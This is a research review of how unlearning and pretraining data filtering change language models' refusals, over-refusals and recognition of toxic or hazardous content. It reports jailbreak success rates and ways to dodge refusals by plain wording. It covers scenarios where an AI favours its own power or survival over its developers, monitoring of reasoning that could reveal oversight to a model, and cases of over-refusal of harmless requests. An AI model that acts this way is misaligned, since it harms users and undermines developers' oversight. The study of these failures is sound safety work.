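An unlearned model asked for help with a dangerous pathogen might refuse, give a wrong answer or produce nonsense. A low WMDP score doesn't distinguish these outcomes, because the test counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would refuse the question in conversation.

Nonsense is common with RMU and isn't limited to hazardous requests. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the forget domain can make a model misbehave on a harmless question. It compares such words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular word appears. A student with an innocent question about a virus might therefore get gibberish, which is as unhelpful as over-refusal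 but wouldn't be included in a count of refusals.

The BlueDot project, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, is one of the few sources here to measure refusals before and after unlearning. It gave many kinds of harmful requests to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and to six versions of it that had unlearned hazardous biology. The original model refused 98% of the requests, as did one variant of RMU. Ordinary RMU refused less often, but the project gives no figure. The version made with a method called IDK-AP refused none. Two others were too incoherent for their refusals to be measured, and the sixth was too incoherent for its results to mean much.

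IDK-AP ("I don't know" with answer preservation) trains a model to say it doesn't know the answers to questions in the forget domain while still answering other questions. Training it to keep answering may have taught it not to decline anything else, including harmful requests, but the project didn't test this explanation. The IDK-AP model also lost a lot of general ability, scoring 47.3% on MMLU compared with 62.5% for the RMU model, so the missing refusals may have been part of that loss.

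The project did not measure over-refusal, which limits what even the 98% figures show.

### How the choice of target changes refusals

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, showed that RMU's random direction is a choice with consequences. They replaced it with directions that mean something to the model. To find one for refusal, they fitted a linear probe to separate activations on harmful instructions from those on harmless ones. They then unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity in two ways, either by pushing the activations on forget text along this direction or by removing the part of the activations that lay along it. For Llama 3, the results were:

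| Version | Harmless instructions refused | Harmful instructions refused | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8% | 98.1% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| Pushed in a random direction | 4.8% | – | 34.0% | 62.7% |
| Pushed in the refusal direction | 100% | – | 31.8% | 62.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | – | 1.9% | 38.4% | 55.1% |

The second and third versions have almost the same WMDP and MMLU scores, but one behaves normally on harmless instructions and the other refuses all of them. A developer who reported only those two scores, as is usual, would not see the difference.

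The effect was weaker in Zephyr-7B, where refusals of harmless instructions rose from 8.6% to 37.5% and refusals of harmful ones fell from 90.3% to 49.0%. In both models, pushing in a random direction raised refusals of harmless instructions by only one percentage point. This is some reassurance about RMU, which also uses a random direction, but it is limited because Dang and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "As an AI language model", so gibberish would count as an answer.

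Their results don't show how a random direction affects refusals of harmful requests. In the one version they tested, which removed a random direction instead of the refusal direction, Llama 3 still refused 98.1% of them. But that version scored 57.5% on WMDP, so it had barely unlearned anything and was nearly the original model.

Models classify a request as harmful and refuse it in separate steps, so it is also unclear which step the refusal direction captured. The model that refused every harmless instruction may have classified them all as harmful.

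### Forgetting everything else

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) described a method in which a developer chooses what a model should keep, such as medicine, and makes it forget the rest. The usual approach is to list what the model should forget.

The method has the model generate varied text and trains it to assign about equal probability to every possible next token. At the same time, it trains the model normally on medical questions and answers. This reduced the share of jailbreak prompts that drew harmful answers from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from about half to at most 0.3%. Fine-tuning on the medical data alone made the model less safe, raising the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful questions from 7% to 16% on one test, so the improvement came from the unlearning.

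The refusals come from a separate rule, not from the model. The rule checks whether the model's predictions are close to uniform and, if they are, replaces the output with "I can't answer the instruction." This response is honest and better than gibberish, but it reflects ignorance rather than recognition of a hazard. The system would respond the same way to a request for a cake recipe that the model had forgotten.

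Over-refusal is therefore part of the design. The largest model in the study solved 71.3% of a set of school mathematics problems before it became a medical specialist and 0.4% afterwards. A hospital might accept that loss, but the developer of a general assistant could not. The rule probably also offers little protection against hazardous medical requests. Harmful prompts trigger it because the model represents them as very different from medical questions, but a question about a fatal overdose resembles other medical questions.

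Sasaki and colleagues also found that light fine-tuning on ordinary instructions brought the rate of harmful answers back to about 40%, so their method, like RMU, suppresses knowledge more than it deletes it.

### Why scrambled activations might disturb refusals

No experiment described so far shows how RMU affects refusals of requests about the forgotten subject. What follows is conjecture based on the method's design.

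The information needed to recognize hazardous requests should survive. RMU changes three layers, so the layers before them process a hazardous request exactly as they did in the original model. The trained layers must respond differently to hazardous and harmless text, or they couldn't scramble only the hazardous text. Łucki and colleagues relied on this when they designed an attack to stop the model from recognizing the hazardous context that triggers the noise. The two kinds of text might even be easier to separate with a linear probe at the scrambled layer than they were before.

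Refusal is more vulnerable because later layers may depend on a signal that RMU overwrites. Suppose a hazardous request originally produces an activation of length 5, with a component of 3, or 60% of its length, along the refusal direction. RMU replaces this activation with a much longer one in a random direction. If activations consist of 4,096 numbers, the new one would typically have only about 1.6% of its length along the refusal direction. With refusal making up so small a share of what the later layers receive, the model would be more likely to produce nonsense than to decline.

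A model could still refuse if its refusal depends on layers before the scrambled ones, or on other words in the prompt. That may be why the two RMU models in the BlueDot project behaved differently. But most of the harmful requests in that test were probably not about biology, so there is no particular reason to expect that RMU scrambled them. A better test would give a model hazardous and harmless biology requests before and after unlearning, and count refusals, wrong answers and nonsense separately for each type of request.

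If the conjecture is right, a developer could give RMU a more useful target. Dang and colleagues mention a variant called ReVa, which steers hazardous text towards refusal so that the model is more honest about what it won't or can't answer. But in their experiments, a similar target made Llama 3 refuse every harmless instruction, so the developer would have to confine the refusals to the forget domain.

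## Does filtering toxic text make a model worse at recognizing toxicity?

The best evidence that models are worse at recognizing harmful content they weren't trained on comes from research on toxic text, meaning text that is profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. Developers were filtering toxic text out of training data by 2019, well before they began to filter out knowledge about weapons. Recognition of toxic text is also easy to test, because researchers have large collections of text that people have labelled as toxic or harmless.

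### Less toxic output, weaker detection

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public text collections, including C4, a cleaned snapshot of the web. They removed every document that scored above a chosen level on Perspective, an automated scorer that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

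To measure toxic output, the researchers had each model continue a set of prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new ones. The table gives the changes relative to the unfiltered C4 model:

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic output |
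|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and lowered the identification score by about 5%, but the drop varied widely between datasets. On ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle insults to minority groups, the AUC fell only from 91.1% to 90.2% (guessing gives 50%). On the last round of DynaHate, an adversarial collection of hate speech, it fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, losing a quarter of its margin above guessing.

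A strict filter also leaves a model with less text to learn from, which could by itself explain the loss. Results from the second collection, the Pile, help to rule this out by showing that the effect depends on which text is removed. A toxicity filter that removed 19% of the Pile lowered toxicity identification by 1.6%, whereas removing all the code and mathematics, also 19%, raised it by 0.2%.

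The smaller losses are less certain because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per filter, and their scores for the unfiltered C4 model differ by up to 1.9 points on a single dataset between two separate comparisons. Still, stricter filters lowered the average score in both collections.

All these models were fine-tuned on labelled examples just before the test, but this did not fully make up for the missing text. The most heavily filtered model still identified toxicity fairly well, with an average AUC of 84, compared with 89 for the unfiltered one. Longpre and colleagues advise prioritising toxicity identification during pretraining, because developers can reduce toxic output later by other means.

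Similar overall accuracy can also hide differences in how well models detect hate speech against particular groups. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave RoBERTa, an older language model, further pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text, after removing posts that a classifier judged hateful. They then fine-tuned every version on the same labelled hate speech. The versions trained on left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit posts had almost the same overall accuracy, 88.8% and 88.3%. But the left-leaning version did better on hate speech against Black people (89.8 vs. 88.0), and the right-leaning one did better on hate speech against white people (86.9 vs. 85.1). The pattern had exceptions; for example, the right-leaning version was worse at detecting hate speech against men.

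Feng and colleagues changed the slant of the training text but did not compare a model trained on hate speech with one trained without it, so their result is only indirect evidence about the effect of removing hate speech. It does suggest that a model's ability to recognize an attack on a group depends partly on the non-hateful text about that group in its training data. A filter that removes harmless discussion of a subject along with the harmful kind could therefore weaken recognition.

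### Adding toxic text on purpose

If removing toxic text weakens recognition, adding some might strengthen it. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) tested this with Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training data. They trained two models at each level.

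Before any safety measures, models trained on more 4chan text were better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones, but they also wrote more toxic text, at least up to 20% 4chan text. General knowledge hardly changed. In models trained on equal amounts of text, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan posts to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%.

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. The simplest method was a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased answers. Another was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. A third was direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The score before the slash is for ToxiGen, and the score after it is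 for a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts. Loss is the error in predicting ordinary text, so a higher loss indicates more damage to general ability.

| Method | Clean model: toxicity | Loss | 10% model: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 | 2.65 |
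| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 10% model started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every method. Prompting tells us the most about recognition, because a model asked to avoid toxicity has to rely on what it has learned about toxicity, whereas in steering, researchers find the toxic direction themselves. On Real Toxicity Prompts, prompting cut the 10% model's toxicity nearly in half but barely changed the clean model's.

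The 10% model's advantage under steering is smaller than it looks, because the same nominal strength damaged that model more. A fairer comparison is between results with similar loss, such as medium steering of the 10% model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). In that comparison, the 10% model does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the 10% model has a clear advantage on both.

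More toxic text helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, 10% and 15% were about equally good and 20% was worse. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern very faintly: the ToxiGen score fell from 39.3 to 37.5 at 15% and rose to 38.2 at 20%. Li and colleagues expect the best proportion to differ for other models.

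They also ran an automated jailbreaking attack with 200 harmful requests, which is closer to the question of hazardous requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model, so training on toxic text gave no protection by itself. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. That is a difference of 15 requests, which could easily be chance.

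### Why more examples might help

Li and colleagues explain their results by the way a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so the directions that stand for different concepts must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

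Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the direction that represents concept i. The dot product is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones.

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical talk about the body. Shifting activations 10 units away from toxicity will also shift them 8 units away from medicine, and the model will get worse at answering patients' questions. If the overlap is 0.2, the same change will shift them only 2 units away from medicine. Overlap also makes detection less accurate, because a medical question will look partly toxic.

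Li and colleagues propose that when a concept has few training examples, its direction is badly entangled with those of other concepts, and that adding examples makes it more distinct. Later training can then suppress the concept with little effect on anything else.

They first tested this on a tiny artificial model that had to represent 12 patterns with activations of only four numbers. The average entanglement could not have been below 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the others. As the researchers added examples of that group, its entanglement fell to nearly the same level as the others'.

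The researchers fitted linear probes to each of Olmo-1B's attention heads, the components that move information between words, using 8,960 statements that people had labelled as toxic or not. Average probe accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The difference is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the 30 most accurate heads.

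This supports part of the explanation, because it indicates that toxicity became easier to read from the activations. But Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the artificial model. Steering also did extra damage to the 10% model, which fits their explanation poorly because suppressing a less entangled concept should do less damage. Perhaps the same steering setting moves activations further when the direction is more pronounced.

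### Deleting harmful text or rewriting it

Developers can also keep a harmful subject in the training data but change how the text treats it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures. They rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 to explain the context and the risks. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned pages scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

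Each model then received the same instruction tuning, including refusal training. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, because harmless fine-tuning of this kind tends to wear refusals away. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complied:

| Text used in pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% |
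| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone was worse than doing nothing. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but the increase is only 5 points, and they give no margin of error. Restricting the corpus to the safest pages may also have narrowed it in other ways.

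The added text produced a much larger improvement, of 23.8 points. However, the models that improved most were also trained on many examples of refusals during pretraining, so they learned the right behaviour as well as the subject. Adding rewritten pages, which contain no refusal dialogues, lowered the rate by 10.2 points. This is better evidence that learning about harmful subjects helps a model, although the rewritten pages also conveyed that the subjects were harmful.

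The test mostly measures how well refusals last. Before the mathematics training, the model with ordinary pretraining and the model with the full set of safety measures both complied with almost no harmful requests. The model with ordinary pretraining had therefore learned to refuse, but its refusals were easier to undo.

Maini and colleagues lowered the rate further, to about 8%, by marking unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining. During generation, a search procedure dropped the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. This fits the idea that a model can form a distinct representation of harm during pretraining and use it later. The method requires unsafe text in the corpus to tag.

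On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the models with safety pretraining were no less helpful than the ordinary model, so their better refusal did not seem to come from refusing everything. However, Maini and colleagues mention a modest drawback from over-refusal in their introduction.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Training data also contains a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model might imitate these systems, so a developer might want to filter this material out. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their filter flagged and replaced 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including most general discussion of AI and stories about villains such as HAL 9000.

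They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two options. One option was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the first AI's own goals. A model that picks at random will choose the misaligned option 50% of the time.

The unfiltered model chose it 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%, so filtering alone helped, unlike in the experiment by Maini and colleagues. Adding text about AI systems that behave well, equal to about 1% of the training data, helped much more, reducing the rate to 9% without any filtering. On scenarios drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% for the filtered model and 6% for the unfiltered model with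 the added text.

These figures come from models before any fine-tuning. At that stage, Li and colleagues' clean model also behaved better, and the advantage of bad data appeared only after they tried to correct the models. Tice and colleagues saw something similar. A model trained on extra text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option 51% of the time at first, but after safety fine-tuning it did so less often than the unfiltered model. The effect wasn't reliable, though, because the increase in misalignment lasted in some models that received the extra text only late in training.

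Tice and colleagues also did not test whether their models could recognize bad behaviour, which is a different skill from choosing well. The filtered model did show some signs of ignorance. Its answers on a personality test were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on undesirable traits. The researchers suspect that it had a poor idea of how an AI system ought to behave. Many of the helpful documents also described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so they exposed the model to the harmful action as well as the right choice.

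Kyle O'Brien, who also worked on this study, does not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. O'Brien thinks models would then know much less about AI, which could make them less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers and the public about the risks of superintelligence. For example, a model that has never read about deceptive AI would be a poor choice for checking whether another model is deceptive.

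Tice and colleagues nonetheless see a case for removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model tell when it is being watched. They would keep the general discussion of bad behaviour and remove the technical details that make such behaviour easier to hide.

### Are weapons different from insults?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish propensities, such as toxicity, from precise knowledge, such as weapons expertise. They argue that this difference explains why filtering worked for them when others had disappointing results. If they are right, the studies of toxic text provide little evidence about whether a developer should filter dangerous biology.

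Filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text or choose misaligned options, but did not come close to eliminating either behavior. With the strictest filter on C4, Longpre and colleagues' model still produced toxic continuations for about 20% of harmless prompts. Tice and colleagues' filtered model still chose the misaligned option almost a third of the time. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored no better than chance on one test of hazardous biology.

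Producing and recognizing toxicity also seem to draw on the same knowledge. Someone who knows which words will hurt a particular group can use them or object to them. Consistent with this, Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters lowered both abilities, and their inverse filter raised both. With weapons, the two abilities should be easier to separate, since a model can learn from news reports alone that nerve agents are deadly.

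But O'Brien and colleagues' distinction mainly explains why filtering removes a capability, and doesn't show that recognition survives. Li and colleagues' mechanism isn't specific to rude language, so any concept with too few examples could end up entangled with related concepts. If a filter removes nearly all text about nerve agents, a model may represent them in much the same way as garden pesticides, which are chemically related. Training the model to refuse requests about nerve agents would then either make it refuse requests about pesticides too, or fail to work. A filter that removes laboratory protocols but leaves news, history and warnings should avoid this problem, but the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* is less selective.

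Some harms don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. The harmful pages that Maini and colleagues used for refusals covered harassment and discrimination, but also malware, hacking and fraud, which require some expertise. They don't break down the effect of filtering by subject, so we can't tell whether the filtered model became worse mainly at refusing requests for abuse, which would support the distinction, or requests for malware, which would count against it.

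The most direct test would be to repeat Li and colleagues' experiment with technical text. Researchers would train models on the same ordinary text plus increasing amounts of text on a hazardous subject (or a harmless stand-in such as medicine), then give every model the same refusal training. They would measure probe accuracy, refusals and over-refusals on that subject. If selectivity improved with more technical text, recognizing weapons requests would depend on exposure just as recognizing toxicity does, and the distinction would fail where it matters most for refusals. If selectivity stayed flat while the models got better at answering technical questions, the distinction would hold.

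Even if the distinction failed, the remedy that worked for toxicity would be much harder to justify for weapons. A model trained on 4chan can write insults that any user could have written without help, so adding such text gives users very little new ability. Adding weapons protocols to improve recognition also gives the model the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out, and anyone who later removes the refusals can use it.

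## Can a model learn to refuse questions on a subject it was never taught?

Rathi and Radford ran an experiment on medicine much like the one needed to follow up the research on toxic text. They took models pretrained with and without medical text and trained them all to refuse health questions. To their surprise, one of the models pretrained without medical text refused these questions twice as often as the model pretrained with it.

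The health questions were harmless, and the models were supposed to refuse every one. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn to recognize a subject that was filtered out of its training data, not whether it can tell dangerous questions on that subject from safe ones.

### How the experiment worked

The four models had 1.8 billion parameters each. One learned from unfiltered text and one from text without medical documents. The other two used token filtering. One used token removal, which hides medical tokens from the model, and the other used loss masking, which leaves them visible but doesn't train the model to predict them.

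The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune each model on 460,000 example conversations to turn it into a chatbot.
2. Fine-tune it again on two kinds of questions. The health questions came from HealthSearchQA, a collection of questions that people often type into search engines, such as "Can lung cancer be cured?" The model learned to reply to these with a one-sentence refusal. The ordinary questions came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, and the model learned to answer them normally.
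3. Ask the model new questions of both kinds.
4. Have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decide which replies are refusals.

Alpaca's requests have much the same sentence structure as the health questions, which makes it harder for a model to tell the two apart by phrasing alone. The researchers ran the refusal training three times, each with a different random seed.

After step 1, the filtered models still tried to answer health questions, so ignorance of medicine was not enough by itself to make them refuse. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, the loss-masking model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The token-removal model described botulism as the formation of a larger cell. This fits the suggestion in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering may not stop a model from trying to comply with harmful requests.

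After the refusal training, the models behaved very differently:

| Pretraining text | Health questions refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Medical tokens removed | Twice the baseline rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens masked | Slightly below the baseline rate | No refusals to speak of |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary questions | Almost as often as health questions |

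The document-filtered model's selectivity was therefore close to zero. It had learned to refuse, but had barely learned which questions to refuse.

Rathi and Radford then repeated the experiment with a single special token as the refusal instead of a sentence. Token removal again produced a refusal rate well above the baseline, loss masking matched the baseline, and document filtering was slightly below it. But this time the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary questions. Its earlier failure must have depended partly on the form of the refusal, so that failure is weak evidence that document filtering stops a model from learning which questions to refuse.

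### Why did the unfiltered model refuse so little?

If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the health questions, even though its refusal training paired every health question with a refusal. By comparison, the ordinary version of Llama 3 refused about 98% of harmful requests in the unlearning experiments.

The unfiltered model could probably tell which questions were about health. But it had learned a lot of medicine during pretraining and had then learned to answer questions helpfully, so the refusal training had to overcome its tendency to answer. The token-removal model knew almost no medicine, so its tendency to answer may have been weaker. The refusal training was also fairly light, since the researchers reused their settings from the chatbot training.

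If this explanation is right, the doubled rate shows that the token-removal model learned refusal faster, and the unfiltered model might catch up with more training. Training all four models until their refusal rates stopped rising would test this. Commercial developers put far more work into refusals than this experiment did, so they shouldn't expect token removal to double their models' refusal rates.

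The result is still reassuring for anyone worried that filtering makes refusals worse, because models trained with either form of token filtering did at least roughly as well as an unfiltered one.

### What the probes found

A model might recognize medical questions without refusing them, so Rathi and Radford also measured recognition directly. They trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from the rest, using their models' activations on about 2 million tokens. Probes on the filtered models were only marginally less accurate than probes on the unfiltered ones. The small token-filtered models did worse, but the gap closed as the models grew.

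Probes separated medical text from other text at least as well in the unfiltered model as in the token-removal model, yet the unfiltered model refused half as often. Token removal's advantage therefore can't come from a clearer internal distinction between medicine and everything else. More likely, the token-removal model was easier to train to act on that distinction.

An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that probes could detect politically sensitive content in the activations of Yi, a Chinese language model, but Yi didn't censor its answers at all. Its training had apparently never connected recognizing such content with censoring it. The refusal experiment shows that developers can make this connection for a filtered subject.

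Rathi and Radford then tested a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease. They fitted probes to models with 61 million parameters, using papers on both fields from medRxiv, a website where medical researchers post new work. The token-filtered models could separate either field from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model could. But they were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling the two fields apart, and also worse than the document-filtered model.

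### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to separate tokens that appeared in its training data from tokens that didn't. A reader who knows no Finnish can pick the Finnish pages out of a pile of English ones, but can't tell which are recipes and which are threats. Medical text would be like Finnish to a token-filtered model, which could recognize it as unfamiliar without understanding it.

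This would explain why filtering toxic text had the opposite effect. An insult usually consists of ordinary words, and a model trained without toxic text has seen nearly all of them in harmless sentences. It therefore can't identify insults by looking for unfamiliar words, and has to understand how someone is using the words.

The difference between the two forms of token filtering also supports the explanation. Loss masking lets a model read medical words, so the model can learn something about them from the text that follows. Token removal, which keeps the words unfamiliar, was the only form that raised the refusal rate.

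The evidence from neurology and infectious disease is less certain because the models in that test were about one thirtieth the size of those in the refusal experiment. Small token-filtered models were also worse at separating medical text from everything else, but that gap closed in larger models. Larger models might catch up at telling the two medical fields apart too, though it's harder to see how a model could learn the difference if it never reads about either field.

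If the explanation is correct, a filtered model refuses medical questions because their words are unfamiliar, so it might also refuse questions about an obscure programming language or a newly invented sport. Researchers could test this by asking about harmless subjects that were missing from the training data for reasons other than filtering, or by using made-up words. If the model refused these questions as often as health questions, it would be detecting novelty, and its refusals would become less accurate as new vocabulary appeared.

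A model can't refuse selectively within a subject it was never taught. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed subjects at once. A developer who wanted a model to refuse questions about infections but discuss neurology would have to leave some medicine in the training data. The same limitation could be a problem for harmless questions near a hazardous subject.

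### Why might document filtering do worse?

The document-filtered model was the worst of the four at telling the two kinds of questions apart. Familiarity with medical words can't explain this on its own, because the model was trained on fewer of them than the unfiltered model but more than the token-filtered one. If familiarity were all that mattered, its refusals should have fallen between theirs.

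Perhaps a model can learn to refuse medical questions in two ways. An unfiltered model can recognize them from its knowledge of medicine, and a token-removal model can recognize them by their unfamiliar words. A document-filtered model may do both poorly, because it has lost much of the knowledge but many of the words are still familiar to it.

The composition of the training data makes this plausible. Only 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one tenth medical. The document filter classed 18% of the documents as medical, so at least 19% were more than one tenth medical and stayed in the training data.

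The filter also discarded a lot of ordinary text, because only about half the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical. The rest probably included everyday material on food, exercise and family life. Losing that material would make questions on those subjects slightly less familiar to the model, which could be one reason it refused so many ordinary requests.

Chance may also have played a part. The three random seeds varied only the refusal training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across pretraining runs. The explanation also has to fit the single-token version, in which the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary questions. If the model had no usable way to tell medical questions from ordinary ones, changing the form of the refusal shouldn't have helped that much.

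This uncertainty matters in practice because the encouraging refusal results come from token filtering, while *Deep Ignorance* and Chen and colleagues both filtered whole documents.

### Pasted text and plain words

Filtered models can use hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt, so refusals matter most when a prompt contains such text. Whether a filtered model would refuse such a prompt depends on what it learned to respond to in training. If it learned to refuse when it sees unfamiliar words, a pasted medical article full of them should make it more likely to refuse. But the article may remove the reason for refusing if the model learned to refuse only when it has no answer.

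Rathi and Radford propose that the model separates trained tokens from untrained ones, but they also say that it only has to refuse questions it can't answer. Asking the model the same health questions with and without a relevant article would help distinguish between these two ideas. This test would also be more useful to a developer than asking the questions alone, because it would show whether the model still refuses when the article supplies the missing knowledge.

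Plain wording could cause trouble even without an article, because a word may have a medical meaning that the filter removed and an everyday meaning that it left in. One published sample question is how to tell a cold from Covid. In the token-removal model's answer, a cold is characterized by "a lack of heat", and in the document-filtered model's answer, a cold occurs below 40°F and a Covid below 70°F. These answers came before the refusal training, but they show the models interpreting a medical word in its everyday sense, as a filtered model might with "agent".

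The refusal test included a good deal of plain language because HealthSearchQA consists of questions from the general public, so the token-removal model's success didn't depend entirely on technical terms. But all five published sample questions name an illness or medical condition. Someone could instead describe signs of a stroke in familiar words, asking why one side of their father's face is drooping and why he can't lift his arm. The researchers' definition of medicine excluded colloquial references to the body.

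*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that questions on a subject the model was never taught would be harder to refuse. The researchers trained models in which a small module learned each dual-use subject, so that switching off a module had about the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. Switching one off mainly made the model worse at predicting a small number of words specific to that subject. If a filtered model relies on those words to recognize the subject, a user may be able to avoid a refusal by describing things instead of naming them.

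A filtered model might not give much help with such a question anyway. The greater risk is a user who describes the request in plain words and supplies a document with the missing details. However, the document would probably contain the unfamiliar words the user avoided.

### How much refusal comes from pretraining?

The filtered models had to learn to refuse during fine-tuning, but some models refuse harmful requests without it. Small base versions of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1, which had only been pretrained, refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests. Their chat versions refused 90%.

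In two of these models, Qwen and Gemma, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism for refusing that pretraining had already produced. Researchers found a direction in the activations of the chat versions that controls refusal. Adding the same direction in the base versions made them refuse more often, and removing it almost eliminated their refusals.

The base models may simply have learned to imitate other chatbots' refusals, if their pretraining data included chatbot conversations. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its data predates ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the requests, but in a different style, often saying that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help, which is a common reply on the internet. Removing the refusal direction did not stop its refusals, so fine-tuning may have changed more in that model.

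Base models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests, and the prompt affects the rate. Pythia, an older model with 12 billion parameters, refused 13% of harmful requests after a plain prompt, but all of them after a prompt that described a helpful and polite assistant. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that the base version of OLMo, another open model, rarely refused when tested on 60 harmful prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo refused nearly all of them.

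Developers can also deliberately teach safer behaviour during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the training text. This reduced a base model's attack success rate on a test of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a second version. The paper also gives examples of poorly reasoned refusals by SafeLM, an earlier model with safety pretraining. SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, and wouldn't help with a diaper advertisement because it concerned children's products.

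A model can learn the general form of a refusal from text that has nothing to do with weapons or medicine, and a filter on those subjects should leave most of that text in place. The connection between a particular hazard and a refusal is easier to lose. If someone on a forum asks how to make a nerve agent and other users tell them to stop, a document filter might discard the whole conversation, including the example of people declining. A token filter could keep the replies but remove the request that prompted them.

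LLaMA 1's replies also suggest why it might be easy to teach a filtered model to refuse. If pretraining has already linked not knowing something with declining to help, refusal training may only need to strengthen that link. This is speculative, and the link can't have been very strong in the filtered chatbots, which answered the question about botulism with confident nonsense.

### Why medicine is an easy test

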